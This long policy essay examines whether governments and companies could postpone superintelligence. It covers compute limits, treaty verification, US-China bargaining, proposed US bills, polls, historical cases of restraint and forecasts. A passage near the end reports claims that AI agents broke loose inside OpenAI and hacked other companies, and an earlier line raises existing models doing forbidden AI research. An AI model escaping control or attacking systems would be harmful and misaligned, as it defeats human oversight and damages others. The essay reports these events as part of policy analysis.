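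Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations will match what 10²⁶ can do today after

*t* = ln(100)/ln(*g*)

years. The table shows how much depends on slowing research.

| Efficiency gain each year | Years until 10²⁴ operations match 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|
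| Sixfold | 2.6 |
| Threefold | 4.2 |
| 50 per cent | 11 |
| 10 per cent | 48 |

The upper limit on computing power would prevent the training of models as capable as today's for 20 years only if training methods became more efficient by less than about 26 per cent a year. In the long run, the ban on research therefore matters more than the limit on computing power. It is also much harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect a new training method, which may be a few pages of mathematics.

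The task has grown harder since Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty. They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. The treaty would leave existing models in use, so inspectors would have to prevent those models, as well as people, from doing the forbidden work.

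The coalition could lower its limits as methods improved. This would put more ordinary research under supervision and require inspectors to look for smaller groups of chips.

### Checking compliance

The 1972 treaty banning germ weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale. Governments would want better assurance that an AI agreement was being kept. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers for the non-profit Safe AI Forum, recommends turning each goal into a specific claim that another party can check. A government could state, for example, that "no training run at this site exceeded 10²⁴ operations last month", rather than that "we are not building superintelligence", which is too vague to check.

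They divide the possible checks into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The table gives an example of how each might work and how it might fail.

| Approach | A possible check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors visit a data centre, read its records and interview staff | The host hides a second site or coaches the staff |
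| Proof-based | An operator gives mathematical evidence that its chips ran an approved program, without revealing the program | The evidence covers only the chips that the operator has declared |
| Infrastructure-based | Devices on chips or power lines record how a site uses its computers | Someone tampers with the devices or uses old chips that lack them |

Proof-based checks come closest to what is needed in the racing models, since they could confirm that a rival was keeping its promise without revealing how advanced its AI systems were. Shih and colleagues say that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Governments could begin with inspections, but they can't yet rely on every method.

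The size of a forbidden project largely determines whether anyone would notice it. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 11,600 H100 chips, which with their cooling might draw 16 megawatts, as much as a small town. Satellites and power companies could help find a site like that. A 100-day run of 10²⁴ operations takes only about 116 chips, which would cost under $4 million, use about 160 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary office building. A strict limit is safer than a loose one, but it is harder to police because the smaller runs it forbids are easier to hide.

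Small gaps in the records could matter too. Suppose the world had ten million such chips and the authorities had located 99.9 per cent of them. If one government gathered the remaining 10,000 in one place, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than four months, enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding so large a site, but only a few months to find it and persuade their governments to act.

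An agreement also has to distinguish training a model from using one. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training attempting tasks, so to an outsider the chips may seem to be running a finished model. Inspectors might struggle to tell the difference from power use alone, but letting them see the programs might reveal secrets that companies and governments want to protect.

### Trade pressure and permanent second place

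Even with better inspections, the two countries would still have to settle what each gets from a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) assume that China will reject any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or economic restrictions, to bring China into a deal that limits both countries.

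The premise rules out some obvious bargains. If both countries slowed down by the same proportion, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the deal lasted. A common ceiling, such as the one in the draft treaty, would let China catch up before both countries had to stop. China might accept a ceiling, but the American government would have to give up the lead that Trump has said matters most. The Baruch Plan ran into a similar dispute in 1946 over which side would give up its advantage first.

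Strong enough pressure might change China's calculation. In the worked example of the model by Abraham and colleagues, with a shared cost of 1, a country that breaks away from a slow pace gains 1.4 on average. A larger penalty would remove the incentive to break away, but 1.4 is more than a sixth of the difference between winning and losing. China's exports to the United States are worth only 2 or 3 per cent of its economy, so its leaders might accept losing them if they thought the race would decide who dominated the world. The same threat could be enough if they thought the winner's advantage was modest.

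Restricting chips puts more direct pressure on China because a shortage slows its AI development whether or not its leaders give in. But the United States has already used much of this leverage. It tightened its restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Threatening to withhold H200 chips will achieve little if Chinese companies are hardly ordering them. A promise to relax the restrictions could be worth more to China, but it would also help China catch up if the deal collapsed.

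China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already see the latest chip restrictions as a test of the détente between the two countries. A failed threat could leave both governments less willing to cooperate. But if each country could hurt the other's economy, each would have a way to punish the other for breaking an agreement.

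### Would American law make anyone wait?

The United States could also restrain its own companies, although Scher and colleagues' estimate suggests that a halt by America alone would gain only about six months. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not make them wait for proof of safety. Members of Congress have proposed stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three, and Reason magazine describes a fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

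| Proposal | Main provisions | Would building have to wait for proof of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar) | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pauses advanced AI development | It goes further, by banning superintelligence |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets up evaluations and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | No |
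| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model | No, only release would have to wait |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | No, but the government could slow development |

None of these is law. Only the Sanders and Casar bill would stop companies from trying to build superintelligence, and Reason objects that it would also criminalise AI systems that already exist. The MONITOR Act would leave a gap for internal use, because a company could build a model and use it to develop a stronger one without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposals for pacing.

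### Voters and the November elections

Most Americans say they would accept slower progress in AI. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9 per cent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a ban, but its result is consistent with Gallup's.

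The respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and some might change their minds if waiting meant losing to China or going without a new medicine. Public pressure may also be weaker in China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The question was about AI products in general, so it does not show what Chinese people think of superintelligence.

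In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI decided few contests other than some local races and ballot measures. But groups that campaigned for AI safety did well, while those funded by the industry did poorly, and strong legislation is now much more likely, according to the article. Casar has said that banning AI that builds better AI is a priority for the new Congress.

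Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter so far. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it became law in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. By Hassabis's estimate, AGI could already have arrived by then.

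## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A law that takes effect in December 2028 may come too late, but people have sometimes stopped dangerous work without waiting for a law. The table compares a possible halt to work on superintelligence with earlier halts, including one that never began. It leaves out the 1940s check on whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air, because it barely interrupted the work.

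| Case | Value to a defector | Capable actors | Detection | Visible accident beforehand | Substitutes | Before or after the thing existed | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy about fission, 1939 | Scientific credit and funding | A few laboratories | Easy | None | None | Before | Weeks | The Paris team published |
| Pledge against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | High, or so leaders feared | Two or three states | Easy for tests, hard for research | None | Large atomic bombs | Before | Never began | Truman's order |
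| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | A few months' lead | Three states, then France | Easy in the air, hard underground | Castle Bravo | Existing warheads | After | Almost three years | Soviet tests |
| Ban on tests in the air, 1963 | Small | Three states, then more | Easy | Castle Bravo | Underground tests | After | 63 years so far | Still in force |
| Countries without the bomb | Varied | 40 or more | Fairly easy with inspections | None, but Hiroshima was known to all | An ally's bomb | Before, in each country | Decades | Ten countries built bombs, the rest still hold back |
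| Germ weapons treaty, 1972 | Small for a nuclear power | Dozens of states | Hard | None widely known | Nuclear weapons | After | The Soviet Union never complied | Still in force |
| Chemical weapons treaty, 1997 | Small | Dozens of states | Easy for declared stocks, hard for hidden ones | None, but armies had used gas | Other weapons | After | 29 years so far | Still in force, with violations |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few months' lead | Many laboratories | Easy | None | Other experiments | Before the riskiest experiments | Seven months | Agreed precautions |
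| More transmissible bird flu, 2012 | Earlier publication | A few laboratories | Easy | None from this work | Other flu research | After | One year | National safety rules |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Fame or fees | Thousands of clinics and laboratories | Hard | None | Embryo screening | Before | Three years to the first known breach | The norm survives |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Almost nothing | Nobody yet | Hard | None | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Before | Two years so far | Still holding |
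| Superintelligence | Possibly dominance | A handful of companies | Easy for large data centres, hard for new methods | Break-ins by AI agents, 2026 | Weaker AI systems, in part | Before | Not begun | |

### What went with restraint that held

Few people had much to gain by breaking the halts that lasted. A country that broke the 1963 treaty would have learned little that it could not learn from underground tests, and a mirror bacterium would be useless even to its maker. Some countries without nuclear weapons would have gained more from building them, but many of those could rely on an ally's weapons. Truman, by contrast, feared that the Soviet Union would get a hydrogen bomb first, and he never tried to negotiate a halt.

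The number of capable actors mattered less than one might expect. Two governments went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, while biologists in many laboratories put off their recombinant DNA experiments. Actors in the same position face similar incentives, so they tend to hold back together or go ahead together. The small number of frontier companies is therefore only a modest reason to hope for a postponement.

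Easy detection helped the biologists keep their word, since a scientist has to publish a discovery to get credit for it. It was not enough to produce restraint in 1950, even though the United States could probably have detected a Soviet test. Heritable editing is harder to detect because a private clinic could hide it. Only one breach is known, but there may have been others.

Accidents have had mixed effects. Fallout from Castle Bravo helped turn the public against nuclear testing, and accidents at federal laboratories led the US government to stop funding some virus research in 2014. The Soviet military, however, carried on after an accident at Sverdlovsk. The biologists of 1974 stopped even though no accident had happened.

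Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA and bird flu under new precautions, and none of these halts ended because somebody had guaranteed that the work was safe. A postponement of superintelligence might end the same way.

The superintelligence case most resembles the hydrogen bomb case. In both, a few rivals foresaw a weapon that might be decisive, and a halt would have had to begin before anyone built it.

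### How much a few cases can prove

Political leaders rejected the two appeals most like a call to postpone superintelligence, Niels Bohr's in 1944 and the hydrogen bomb advisers' in 1949. If such appeals succeed with probability *p*, and each outcome is independent, the chance that both fail is (1 − *p*)². This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 78 per cent, so two failures are consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with any success rate from zero to 78 per cent.

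Even that calculation overstates the strength of the evidence. The outcomes were not independent, because the same few governments and many of the same scientists took part in both. With eight features and only 11 past cases, anyone can find a combination of features that fits the results. The value to a defector deserves more weight than the other features because the racing models give a reason to expect it to matter.

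Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and policy, thinks people who study such cases underestimate how common restraint is. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he lists more than a dozen technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Edward Teller, for example, had plans for a bomb of 10,000 megatons, 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam War era.

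Maas argues that people remember dangerous new weapons and broken treaties, while a technology that nobody built gets little mention or leaves no record at all. When a government gives up a technology because of the danger, later writers may also assume that it would never have worked. These gaps in the record could make restraint look much rarer than it was. Suppose historians know of 30 dangerous technologies that people built and 10 that they abandoned, which suggests that people hold back a quarter of the time. If only one in three abandoned technologies left a record, people actually abandoned 30 and held back half the time.

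Some of the missing evidence points the other way, however. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme from the public for well over a decade, which made the 1972 treaty look more successful than it was. The abandoned technologies that left no record are also likely to be minor ones, because a great power that gave up a weapon it badly wanted would have left behind budgets, memoirs and objections from generals.

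### What survives a stricter test

In a good case of restraint, people give up something feasible and valuable because it is dangerous. Much of the catalogue fails this test. Teller's giant bomb had few conceivable uses that a smaller hydrogen bomb could not serve, and the neglect of sawmills had nothing to do with danger. Maas accepts that cost, redundancy or political infighting explains many of the decisions, and he attributes only "a few cases" to real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion.

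The nuclear programmes are the most important cases that remain. Maas counts about 31 to 38 that governments undertook or considered. Ten countries built bombs, so roughly 70 per cent of the programmes did not produce one. This is close to the share of capable countries that have held back, and better than President Kennedy expected in 1963. Weather control also remains to some extent, since the American military had used it to lengthen the monsoon over North Vietnamese supply routes, though it never looked likely to win the war.

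These cases show that governments sometimes give up military technology that works, but not that they would give up something they expected to bring lasting dominance. Maas warns against much optimism about AI. He says restraint was easier in the past when development took a long time and brought no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled the technology, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought these conditions were weak or missing for AI. Polls now suggest considerable public unease about AI in the United States, but the other two conditions are still missing.

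### Case studies of protest

Public unease matters more if protest can turn it into policy. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) examines whether it can. The piece appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good as effectively as possible. It responds to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity always spread eventually.

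Harrison replies that even a technology that eventually spreads can spread slowly, and that electricity is a poor comparison for AI. Individual inventors did much of the early work on electricity, whereas a few very large companies are developing AI amid rivalry between great powers. Harrison therefore chose technologies with strong commercial or strategic backing and estimated how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each decision.

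| Decision | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tougher British climate policies, 2019 | 40 to 70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| European halt to approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20 to 40 |
| German phase-out of nuclear power, from 2011 | 10 to 30 |
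| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, 1970s | 5 to 25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's change of policy | 5 to 15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of Soviet warheads, early 1990s | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden's decision against the bomb, 1960s | 1 to 15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1 to 10 |

These figures are informed guesses. Harrison spent only two to four hours on each case, had taken part in AI protests and warned that important facts might be missing. The list also includes only decisions that went at least partly the protesters' way, so it cannot show how often protest fails.

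The pattern is still plausible. Harrison's estimates fall when a decision needs several governments. Protest did more to change Reagan's policy than to produce the treaties that followed, and more to bring about the first national bans on CFCs than the stricter international rules. Postponing superintelligence would also need a decision by at least two governments.

Germany is a useful case because it gave up a lot of money. A 2010 law that kept its nuclear plants open longer was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. After the 2011 Fukushima meltdown in Japan, mass protests and the threat of losing votes to the Greens led Chancellor Angela Merkel to reverse the law. But Germany could get electricity in other ways, and no rival could dominate it by keeping reactors open.

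The ban on CFCs was easier still. The chemical company DuPont supported a treaty once it expected to profit from replacements. The United States also stood to gain about $3.5 trillion from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country joined. Its position therefore matched Safe Harmony in the racing models, where restraint is beneficial whatever others do. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier AI models and notes that countries have not treated restraint as in their own interest.

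Major accidents helped several of these campaigns, but Europeans turned against genetically modified crops without one. Harrison credits hostile news coverage and a broad alliance of environmentalists, farmers, consumers and religious groups, who campaigned mainly about injustice rather than risk. The same approach may work against a data centre, but it is less likely to persuade a government that thinks a rival is about to gain decisive power.

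### Forecasts of a pause or treaty

History leaves plenty of room for judgement, so the expectations of practised forecasters are useful. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), 83 forecasters gave a 3 per cent chance, with a range of 1 to 10 per cent, that any of the three companies would announce before 2026 a pause for safety reasons on all training runs above a certain size. None of the companies announced one.

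By October 2026 a pause by at least one company seemed much more likely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reports the 10 October odds from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on 30 November, a month after the market's deadline. But even a correct bet on one company's pause would be little evidence about a lasting halt by all of them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also complains that prediction markets cover few questions and that the rules for settling bets often cause trouble.

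The best available forecast comes from the Swift Centre, which runs panels of expert forecasters. The panel gave a 19 per cent chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or compulsory, would cause a delay of a year or more in developing AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Oscar published the results in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* in December 2026 for Macroscopic Ventures, which commissioned them. Oscar calculates from the forecast that the average delay would be about eight months and the median about four.

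The forecasters disagreed most about longer delays. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17 to 80 per cent, largely because they disagreed about how quickly China would catch up and how likely a deal with it was. Multiplying those estimates by the panel's 19 per cent chance of a one-year delay gives a 3 to 15 per cent chance of a delay of two years or more. The forecasters thought a long delay would need government action, which would be more likely after an AI disaster.

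They also disagreed about whether the US government would impose even a one-month delay. Four put the chance at 25 to 30 per cent and four at 55 to 70 per cent, and the lower group tended to expect advanced AI sooner. Todd found that forecasters with excellent records had expected AI to progress too slowly. If this panel has made the same mistake, the government would have less time and be less likely to act, which is a reason to suspect that 19 per cent is too high. Oscar suggests it could instead be too low, since a short pause might give people time to organise a longer one.

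Other experts have given opinions without probabilities. In mid-September, Forlini's *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reported that experts expected no such deal from the Washington summit, which produced none. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also doubted there would be a deal but did not rule one out. The 350 foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) disagreed about nearly everything, but they agreed that nobody was prepared to govern the AI systems they expected by 2035.

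AI researchers are more willing to slow down than these forecasts might suggest. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though those who want a slowdown may not expect one.

None of these forecasts is about a postponement that lasts until somebody can guarantee safety. The Swift Centre panel put the chance of a delay of a year or more at 19 per cent. If a guarantee is more than a year away, the panel's estimate implies that the chance of a postponement until then is below 19 per cent.

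### What is new about AI

An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Those negotiators could forbid a distinct event, the explosion of a bomb, but AI improves by degrees, and nobody knows which model will be the first that people cannot control. Scher and colleagues define their treaty's limits mainly by computing power, which is easier to measure than danger but only loosely related to it.

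Without an agreed limit, developers can take a series of risks that each look acceptable. Suppose every new model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. After 20 models, the chance that at least one has done so is about 33 per cent, even though nobody decided to accept a risk that large.

AI also earns money at every stage of development. A half-finished atomic bomb earned nothing, and governments paid for nearly all the weapons in the table. AI companies can sell each model and use the money to build the next, so a halt would cost them revenue immediately. Their customers would lose something too, which was not true of a ban on nerve gas. In 2023, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Harrison valued it at about $5 billion and thought AI companies had far less to spend on lobbying than oil companies did.

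The danger to the winner is the main reason to expect more restraint than in the past. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, writes that he believes there is about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. At that risk, a government that trusted its rival to wait should wait too, unless it thought the benefit of winning outweighed the harm of everyone dying.

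Mirror bacteria, like a superintelligence, could kill their makers, but they offer almost no prize. Atomic bombs offered a large prize, and the physicists had ruled out the danger of igniting the air. A superintelligence might offer the largest prize of all and still destroy whoever built it. Governments that believe only in the prize will race to build one, so whether they postpone it depends largely on what convinces them of the danger.

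The AI accidents of 2026 have been only partly convincing. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, but that OpenAI did not admit this until the end of that month, and then only partly. All three want AI development halted, so they have a reason to stress such events. The break-ins did help change Amodei's mind about slowing down, but they have not yet led to a federal law.

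In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks campaigners should press the US government for a pause if an incident about ten times as severe occurs in the next six months. Otherwise, he thinks persuading AI companies or the state of California is more promising. To bring about a pause, an accident would have to be bad enough to frighten governments but involve a system that people could still stop, and such an accident may not happen before somebody builds a superintelligence.
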